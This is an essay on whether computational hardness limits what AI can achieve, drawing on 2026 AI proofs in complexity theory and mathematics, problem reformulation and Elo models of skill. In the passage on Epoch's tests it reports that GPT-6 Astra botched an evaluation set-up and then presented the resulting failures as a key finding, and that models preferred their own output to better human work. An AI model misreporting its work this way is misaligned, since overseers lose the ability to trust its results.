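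The actual algorithm is much further from being useful. Szeider calculated that the version achieving the main bound only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The simpler version in the main text does the same below 2^(10^10) variables. Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slightly weaker bound.

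No human had found the method in 27 years, but human theorists caught up within a few weeks. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that, a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and proof approaches.

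Nothing changed for people who use SAT solvers. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL. The guarantees for hard problems in general did not improve either. The best guaranteed running time for the travelling salesman problem still grows as roughly 2^n, because translating a problem with n cities into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If the translation needed n² variables, for instance, even a somewhat subexponential method for 3-SAT would be slower than solving the original problem directly. Many of the hardness results that depended on the hypothesis may also be true, but they now need another justification.

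The episode weakens the intractability argument in one respect, because anyone who uses a conjectured limit to predict what AI cannot do now has to allow for AI disproving the conjecture. But the conjecture was already a poor guide to practice, since CDCL solvers handled enormous formulas while nearly everyone believed it.

### Where P versus NP stands

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for an n × n table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The minus signs allow enough cancellation for a computer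 to find the determinant in about n³ steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n.

Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations and OpenAI proved one of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial but are far below 2^n, and they are weak at ordinary sizes. If the hidden constant is 1, Anthropic's bound for a table of 1,000 rows is only about half a million operations, fewer than it takes to compute the determinant, which is an easy problem.

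P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the VP result. The next day, OpenAI announced that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which required proving that no faster method exists. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

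Fortnow disagrees about the timing. He also believes that P ≠ NP, but wrote on December 3 that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that it is hard to justify confidence about what centuries of work will not achieve. The reply has some force because Fortnow admits that when he wrote an article on the subject in 2022, he failed to imagine that within five years AI would be finding proofs of the kind he publishes.

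A proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP might not affect the intractability argument much. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true but the algorithm too slow to use. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

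### What skeptics can say in reply

A skeptic can object that these successes are a biased sample. People notice the problems they can solve and, as Aaronson suspected, never attempt searches they know are hopeless. Engineers also tend to write their problems in forms that solvers handle well. Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, P = NP would let anyone do today that they can't already do by other means. Examples may be hard to think of partly because people stop formulating tasks that nobody can do.

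Some of the failures are small and look harmless. Take a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. It is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting it in the style of a CDCL solver takes exponentially many steps, and ordinary solvers slow to a crawl at around a dozen pigeons. (A proof that can count pigeons is very short.)

The objection is a good one against the claim that most problems are easy. It is weaker for proteins, since biologists did not pick them for being easy to compute, although CASP does exclude those whose structures experimenters cannot determine. But the objection also supports the intractability argument less than it seems to. If people have stopped attempting certain tasks, we cannot tell from the tasks they do attempt whether a more capable agent would also fail at the others. The bias may therefore hide AI's advantages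 as well as its limits.

Another objection is that rivals, unlike nature, can choose hard instances. Gwern acknowledges this for Quicksort, which an attacker can slow down by sending it lists in the worst possible order. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach demonstrated this kind of attack on a network-monitoring system in 2003. They sent packets chosen to trigger the worst case of its internal tables, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, and after six minutes the system was dropping up to 71% of its traffic.

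The usual defence is to make some choices at random. A randomised Quicksort is fast on average for every list, because an attacker cannot predict which elements it will use to divide the list. This works when the weakness is in the method. When the problem itself is hard, an opponent can still do damage, but only by finding hard instances and forcing the other side to solve one exactly. A company that wants to disrupt a competitor's delivery planning has little control over where the customers live, and the competitor can accept a route that is 1% longer than the shortest one. Hard inputs chosen by an opponent are therefore a real danger for systems that accept input from strangers, and a smaller one for planning in general.

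Cryptography is the skeptics' best example, because its designers deliberately make problems hard. A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key, not just in the worst case, and still easy to use for anyone who has the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

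P ≠ NP would not guarantee that such ciphers exist. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and nobody has proved that we don't live in it. Cryptographers therefore rely on particular problems that researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to solve. They have stronger grounds for relying on some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), because Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random instances of one lattice problem would also solve the worst cases of certain others. They still have to assume that those worst cases are hard.

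AI has started to undermine some of these choices. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had cited discoveries by AI companies when it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most secure connections on the web rely on these systems.

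The replacements have also been attacked, so far with less effect. In late November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for structured lattice problems of the type that some post-quantum standards rely on. Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that if the result was correct, these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm's constants apparently made it impractical even on a large quantum computer. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards. The weaknesses disclosed on December 5 are unrelated to this work and, according to the two companies, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

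So lazygraduatestudent's point about encryption holds for a well-designed cipher, as long as the opponent cannot get the key some other way. But nobody can be sure which ciphers are well designed, and AI systems have found flaws that human experts had apparently missed. If Prince's advice reflects what the models found, those flaws are in mathematics that cryptographers have studied for decades. The example is also hard to generalise, because people design ciphers to be hard to break, whereas nobody designs a delivery route or a protein to be as hard as possible to work out.

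## Can restating a problem avoid a hard search?

The number of possibilities an agent has to search depends on how it describes the problem. A reformulation describes the same problem in new terms, without changing its rules, so that a long search becomes short or unnecessary. Premise 1 of the intractability argument, that most of an intelligent agent's tasks belong to hard classes, could therefore be true of the tasks as people first state them and still leave a clever agent little searching to do.

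### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black published the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares. The obvious approach is to lay dominoes one at a time and back up whenever an uncovered square has no free neighbour. Dead ends tend to appear late because there are so many ways to cover most of the board. An intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon report in *In Search of Insight* (1990) that a computer program needed 758,148 placements to rule out every possibility.

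Counting colours shows that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if the missing ones are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same argument works on a board with a thousand squares to a side, where searching through the possible arrangements would take far too long.

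If the two missing squares have different colours, the counts balance and the argument doesn't settle whether dominoes can cover the board. For that case, Ralph Gomory redescribed the full board as a closed loop that visits every square once. Colours alternate along the loop, so removing one black and one white square leaves stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes laid end to end can fill. All 1,024 boards of this kind can therefore be covered.

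Kaplan and Simon studied how people think of counting colours. They gave participants one of four boards: blank, coloured, labelled with the words "black" and "pink", or labelled with the words "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board finished about twice as fast as those with the blank one, and needed an average of 1 hint instead of 3.14. The other two groups fell in between. Most people began by looking for a covering. One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours and filled 61 notebook pages without finding the answer. Those who succeeded tended to notice what stayed the same across failed attempts, such as the two leftover squares always having the same colour. Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight is also a search, but through possible descriptions of the problem, and that looking for such constants narrows the search.

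Relevant knowledge also narrows the search. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess experts did better on the puzzle than other people but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players already pay attention to the colours of the squares, so the experts presumably had less need to restate the problem.

### Short proofs from new variables

The chessboard puzzle resembles the pigeonhole formula that defeats SAT solvers, because each of the 32 black squares needs its own white partner and there are only 30 white squares. Haken proved that resolution, the rule of inference behind CDCL solvers, takes exponentially many steps to refute the formula for n + 1 pigeons and n holes. Resolution combines two clauses that disagree about one variable. For example, it derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A refutation repeats this until it reaches a clause with no terms left,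 which nothing can satisfy. In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that the shortest resolution proofs for the mutilated chessboard also grow exponentially with the length of the board's side.

Stephen Cook had published a way around this in 1976. Cook's proof uses extended resolution, which also lets the prover define a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. For the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes, Cook defines a new variable q(i, j), which is true in either of two cases:

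- pigeon i is in hole j;
- pigeon i is in hole n, and pigeon n + 1 is in hole j.

The new variables describe a rearrangement. Pigeon n + 1 leaves, and whichever pigeon was in the last hole moves into the hole that pigeon n + 1 left. Suppose there are four pigeons and three holes, with pigeon 2 in hole 3 and pigeon 4 in hole 1. Pigeon 4 leaves and pigeon 2 moves to hole 1, leaving hole 3 empty. If the four pigeons had fitted into three holes without sharing, the remaining three would fit into two. Repeating the step puts two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The proof takes on the order of n⁴ steps.

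These definitions add no information, and a prover could in principle replace each new variable with what it stands for. But each definition mentions three variables from the layer before, so expanding 20 layers would turn a single variable into about 3.5 billion. The definitions let a prover represent a complicated arrangement with one symbol and reason about it as if it were simple, while resolution without them has to work through the arrangements piece by piece.

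Programs can sometimes find their own shortcuts. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere presented short proofs for mutilated chessboards that a solver had found automatically. The solver used a stronger rule than resolution, which let it discard a partial covering when another was at least as good, and it did not count colours.

### Missionaries and cannibals

*On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), by the computer scientist Saul Amarel, studied the same effect in planning. It used a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. Amarel worked through a series of descriptions of the puzzle, each of which left less to search.

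A planner that tracks each person separately has 128 states, since six people and a boat can each be on either bank. But it makes no difference which missionary is where, so a planner can record only how many missionaries and cannibals are on the left bank, and where the boat is. That gives 32 states. The safety rule leaves 20 of these, and the planner can reach only 16 of them from the start. Amarel also noticed that running a solution backwards and swapping the banks gives another solution, so a planner can search for half a plan and obtain the rest by symmetry.

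The largest gain came from looking at the safe states together. A state is safe only if the left bank has all the missionaries, none of them, or equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Every plan therefore has to get from all the missionaries on the left bank to none through states with equal numbers, and whether this is possible depends on the size of the boat. If the boat holds four, the group can keep the numbers equal throughout. Two missionaries and two cannibals cross, one of each returns, and they repeat this until everyone is over. For 100 missionaries and 100 cannibals, that gives a plan of 197 crossings without any search.

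This directly answers the claim that planning takes too much computation as problems grow, at least for problems this regular. But Amarel found the regularities by hand. He wanted to understand how a machine might restate problems by itself, which no machine could do in 1968.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. It concerns how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing does fairly well. In a grid of whole numbers, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those into unit distances. By choosing distances that arise in more and more ways as n grows, Erdős obtained slightly more than n pairs, about n^(1 + c/log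 log n) for a constant c. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the AI's proof and reflections by each of the nine mathematicians involved. The proof begins by treating the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. It then replaces these numbers with richer number systems that form a lattice, or regular grid, in f complex dimensions. Certain steps in this lattice have length exactly 1 in every dimension. If we keep only one dimension, the lattice points become points in an ordinary plane, and each of those steps still joins two points one unit apart.

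The gain comes from letting f grow while the region containing the points keeps a fixed width in each dimension. The number of points, n, is then at most A^f, and the number of unit distances is at least about B^f, where A and B are constants and B is larger than A. The number of unit distances therefore grows at least as fast as n raised to the power log B / log A, which is above 1. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives a 14,831-line formal proof of the theorem in Lean that assumes two earlier results.

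Most of the nine mathematicians emphasised known tools and persistence. Thomas Bloom wrote that a human solver would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. Few people met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded complexity. He had considered letting the complexity grow, but it seemed daunting and such attempts often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent studying the AI's solution, they would have found one. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

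Arul Shankar saw more originality in the AI's approach. Erdős had fixed the number system and used more and more prime numbers, whereas the AI fixed the primes, varied the system and let its dimension grow. Shankar found the growing dimension much less common in number theory. The model's written reasoning moved quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

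Will Sawin explains why the change of description mattered. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to fix a number system of this type and let the region grow, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound for any such system. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a more complicated system would help. The model therefore found a reformulation, though it built it from existing parts, and it had to persist without any sign that the approach would work. Experts could have found it too, as Wood points out, but the model still had an advantage because deciding what to look for is part of solving a problem.

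The result gives less evidence about how often AI can do this. Wood notes that it leaves out all the times AI has produced a false proof. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns whether a set of loops in a network can cover every link exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a proof that had few new ideas but combined and extended earlier methods. The prompt called for up to 64 agents to work in parallel for at least eight hours before giving up.

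### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which AI helped to refute in July 2026, concerns maps defined by polynomials. Such a map might take three numbers and return three others, each calculated by multiplying and adding the originals. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

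Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Terence Tao notes in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is easy to check. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

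Finding the map was much harder. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, and all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such a map.

Tao then explained the map in terms of multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could be the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product and the map cannot be reversed. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the product moves its roots only slightly. We can still tell which root belonged to which polynomial, so the map is reversible near any such pair. The last step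 is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that one exists, but did not have a fully satisfying geometric explanation.

Most of the apparent coincidences disappear in this description. But mathematicians worked out the description after they had the counterexample, and Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. The model may have used a similar idea or reached the map some other way. The counterexample is therefore good evidence that AI can solve a problem even when the search looks hopeless, but weaker evidence that it does so by coming up with the kind of description people find illuminating.

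### Finding a description is also a search

Skeptics can reply that reformulation only shifts the difficulty to finding the right description. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests 2^k + t as a rough measure of a proof's difficulty, where t is the time an expert would need to complete the proof after receiving a hint of k bits. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints. "Look for a counterexample" might be a hint of one bit, though it was worth more here because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist.

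The search for a useful hint is itself exponential, because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If each candidate takes an hour to explore, trying every 20-bit hint would take one person about 120 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI model could do it in under five days, but a further thousandfold increase in effort would add only about 10 bits. Knowledge makes more difference than speed, because it makes useful hints shorter. An agent whose experience cuts a 40-bit hint to 20 bits has about a millionth as many candidates to search.

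Gowers suspected that the unit distance proof needed a fairly short hint, and that AI has an advantage on problems of this type because it knows so much of the literature and can spend time on unlikely ideas. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof on the related problem of the number of distinct distances would have needed a much longer hint. But he saw no obvious sign that AI explores possible hints less efficiently than people do, and he did not expect progress to level off soon.

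No one knows a general method for finding good descriptions, and there are reasons to doubt that one exists. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a resolution proof of nearly the shortest length. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed in 1998 that an efficient method of this type for proofs with new variables would break RSA encryption. Their result is a reason for doubt only if RSA is secure, and weaknesses that AI models found in December 2026 may have undermined that security. Both results concern methods that always succeed, so an agent that only sometimes finds a good description can still do better than one that finds them less often.

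Tests by the research group Epoch AI suggest that current models are not reliably good at this outside mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

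Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported similar results from an earlier round in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person who had questioned the set-up would have seen that the experiment was measuring the wrong thing.

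Epoch also tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which asked models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is demanding because the testers had picked a successful human technique from among many research projects, and it covers only one technique. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model that can find a new construction in geometry will find new approaches in any field.

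Part of the difference may be that failure is clearer in some tasks than in others. A model that finds a gap in its proof has a reason to try again, while a mediocre research plan gives no such signal. For the cycle double cover conjecture, the instructions also required the model to keep going, so models may rely on first attempts partly because of how people set up the tasks.

### Problems without a shortcut

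Some problems stay hard however they are described. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins a version of chess played on boards of any size takes exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P = NP. The recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP similarly rule out an efficient algebraic shortcut for the permanent.

The mutilated chessboard can make restating a problem look more promising than it is, because the general domino problem was never NP-hard. Computers can quickly determine whether dominoes will cover any given shape by treating it as a problem of pairing neighbouring squares. Cristopher Moore and John Michael Robson proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard for L-shaped pieces of three squares. A counting argument may still settle particular shapes, but one that works for all of them is unlikely to exist.

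These results limit the use of restatement as a general way around hard problems. They don't show which everyday tasks lack a shortcut, and a planner rarely needs to solve every case. The skeptics' argument holds only if the tasks that decide real outcomes have little structure to exploit, which is an unproven claim about those tasks.

### Copying a reformulation

A reformulation is often easy to use once somebody has explained it. A child can follow the colour argument, and human theorists simplified the refutation of ETH within days. The unit distance result spread just as quickly. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the lower bound on the number of unit distances to about n^1.014, and Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) cited that figure a week after OpenAI's announcement. By June, *Optimizing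 Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) had built on that work and on a public discussion among mathematicians.

If the discoverer publishes a reformulation that an AI found, humans can use it too, so any lead from a single reformulation is temporary. But discoverers don't always publish. OpenAI and Anthropic published their mathematical proofs but withheld details of the cryptographic weaknesses their models found, and an agent in a contest would have a similar reason to keep a useful idea to itself.

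Learning one reformulation also doesn't enable people to find the next. Sawin examined whether the unit distance construction would extend to the distinct distances problem or to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both.

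## How does a small edge in skill turn into wins?

An agent that searches faster or finds better descriptions of its problems may still be only slightly better than its rivals. Premise 4 of the intractability argument is that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly larger reward. Gwern considers this particularly doubtful in competition, where a horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead wins the race. He also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose ranking moved with small changes in how well its neural network predicted the next move. Board games are a good test of the premise because they have millions of recorded results and a standard measure of skill.

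### From ratings to results

In the version of the Elo system that Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, set out, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game the player's rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the score the formula predicts, and k controls how quickly ratings move. Players who do better than predicted gain rating points until the predictions fit. A lead of 400 rating points gives a predicted score of 0.91, and each further 400 multiplies the predicted ratio of points won to points lost by ten.

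Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the linear rise in ratings that Princeton CITP's blog cited as evidence of diminishing returns is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, then adds 500 points and multiplies the odds by almost 18. That is far less than a thousand, but it turns an even contest into one where the stronger side takes about 95% of the game points.

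Gwern's main example compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, probably the best engine of 2016. Komodo's 476-point lead gives it an expected score of 0.94 per game. If it wins each game with probability 0.94, it wins about 99.8% of five-game matches.

This calculation treats the expected score as the chance of winning, which ignores draws. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in 100 games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. In the second case, Komodo never loses a match and fails to win only when all five games are draws, about once in 40,000 matches. Ignoring draws may therefore slightly understate Komodo's chance of winning a match.

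Draws matter more between close rivals. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 fast games that a January 2026 version of the engine Stockfish played against other engines. It scored 64.0% by winning 33% of the games, drawing 62% and losing 5%. At those rates it would win about 77% of five-game matches, tie 17% and lose 5%. Treating 64% as its chance of winning each game, with no draws, gives nearly the right share of match wins (75%) but about five times too many losses (25%).

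Carlsen and Komodo also earned the ratings in Gwern's example against different opponents. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have faced one another, directly or through a chain of common opponents. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a list for ordinary chess, rates Stockfish 18 at 3612. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the same engine at 3829 and 4093 in two variants that shuffle the starting position. The highest and lowest of these ratings differ by 481 points, more than the gap in Gwern's example.

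ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2804 in December 2026. If we ignore the mismatch between the human and engine rating scales, the Elo formula predicts that he would score one point in about 106 games against an engine rated 3612, and one in about 1,670 against an engine rated 4093. Neither estimate is reliable, but the engines are clearly stronger. Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006 without winning a game, and engines have improved enormously since.

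### How length amplifies an edge

A player with a 55% chance of winning each game, or a rating advantage of about 35 Elo points, is only a slight favourite in a single game. The player's expected lead in wins grows in proportion to the number of games, n, while the typical size of random swings grows only as √n, so the lead eventually becomes much larger than the swings. The table assumes no draws and independent games.

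| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Because of the square root, a very small edge takes many games to show. Halving an edge quadruples the number of games a player needs for the same chance of finishing ahead. A player who wins 51% of games needs about 2,500 games to reach the 84% chance that a player who wins 55% reaches in 101.

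A small edge in skill also compounds within a single game. Gwern describes a "leaky pipeline", in which a result depends on a long series of actions, each with a small risk of a blunder. Over 40 moves, a player who errs on 1% of moves gets through 67% of games without an error, and one who errs on 2% gets through 45%. Over 200 moves, the figures are 13% and 1.8%, so the first player avoids errors in more than seven times as many games. Similarly, in work that passes through five stages, someone who does 10% better at each stage produces 61% more if the gains multiply.

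But extra moves amplify an edge much more when a contest adds up many small gains and losses than when one mistake settles everything. Suppose the first error loses. In a game of 40 moves each, the more accurate player wins about 47% of the time, loses 23% and draws 30%. Longer games produce fewer draws, but the more accurate player's share of wins never rises much above two-thirds, because the opponent errs only twice as often. If the winner is instead whoever has made fewer errors by the end, extra moves keep helping, and over 400 moves the more accurate player wins about 85% of games.

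### Skill and luck

Even a long contest may not reward skill if chance decides most of it. Duersch and colleagues compared games by rating every player in large collections of results, including 4.25 million chess games and more than 190,000 two-player poker tournaments. A wide spread of ratings indicates skill, because in a game of pure chance everyone would end up with about the same rating. The researchers also created "50%-chess" by replacing the results of half the chess games with coin flips.

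The table covers players with at least 25 matches. The spread is the standard deviation of their ratings, and the third column shows the expected score of a player rated one standard deviation above the opponent. The last column shows how many matches that player must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

| Game | Spread of ratings | Score when one standard deviation better | Score of the 99th percentile against the 1st | Matches needed |
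|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 79% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 69% | 89 |
| Poker (two players) | 23 | 53% | 67% | 105 |
| Crazy Eights (two players) | 15 | 52% | 60% | 239 |

Poker depends on skill about as much as chess would if coin flips decided three-quarters of the games. Each poker tournament already includes many hands and decisions, but these aren't enough to average out the luck of the cards. Duersch and colleagues explain that some people still make a living from poker because they play an enormous number of matches, often several at once, and look for weak opponents. Paired poker players differed by 1.32 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.66 in chess. A small edge that is worth very little in one contest can therefore be worth a lot to someone who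 can repeat the contest and choose opponents.

A game can involve a lot of skill, a lot of luck, both, or neither. *Ludometrics* (2018) rates chess high only on skill, slot machines high only on luck, poker high on both, and tic-tac-toe low on both. A narrow spread of ratings can therefore arise because chance decides many matches or because the players are close in ability.

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, built a model that separates these causes. If s is the difference in skill, the better player's chance of winning is

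α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here α is luck, the fraction of contests that a coin flip effectively decides, and β is the "depth of competition", the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors. When α is zero, a player one level above their opponent wins 73% of contests, and a good enough newcomer could win almost every time, even if the existing players are nearly equal. With α at 0.2, even an infinitely skilled player wins only 90% of the time.

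This difference matters for predicting how AI would do. If human results in a field look nearly random because of luck, the same luck limits a machine's chance of winning each contest, and it can only rely on playing many. If they look random because the humans are evenly matched, we can't tell from the results how a much better player would do. Jerdee and Newman found that sports and games are mostly shallow, with little evidence of luck beyond what the shallowness explains. The depth was 1.0 for professional basketball, 1.2 for online chess and 1.4 for tennis.

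In social competition, hiring between computer science departments had a depth of 4.3 and dominance contests among captive hyenas about 100, so rank usually decided the outcome. But even a far weaker competitor often had some chance of winning. Rank is not the same as skill, since a highly ranked department may win a hiring contest through reputation alone. The results suggest that board games are an imperfect guide to struggles for status or power, where the gaps may be larger and upsets harder to eliminate.

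### Headroom

To win more often, a better player also needs headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful child can always draw, however intelligent the opponent is.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta completed a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had already come close to playing without mistakes, losing only a handful of games over four decades. In 1992 he played Schaeffer's program Chinook, which could already search through positions far faster than any person. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew the other 33. Chinook's speed won it very few games because Tinsley seldom made a mistake it could exploit.

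Chess between the best players shows signs of the same ceiling. Carlsen and Caruana drew all twelve regular games of their 2018 world championship match, and Carlsen then won the faster tie-breaks 3–0, when both had less time to find good moves. Among engines, draws made up 64.5% of the 243,600 fast games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025). White won 29.4% and Black 6.0%, a difference large enough to suggest that many games began from openings that favoured White. (A sufficiently large head start can outweigh skill altogether.)

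Most experts expect that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If it does, the best engines' Elo ratings may not have much further to rise. Suppose a perfect player beat today's best engine in 20% of games and drew the rest. It would average 0.6 points per game, which corresponds to a lead of only about 70 Elo points, no matter how much computation it used.

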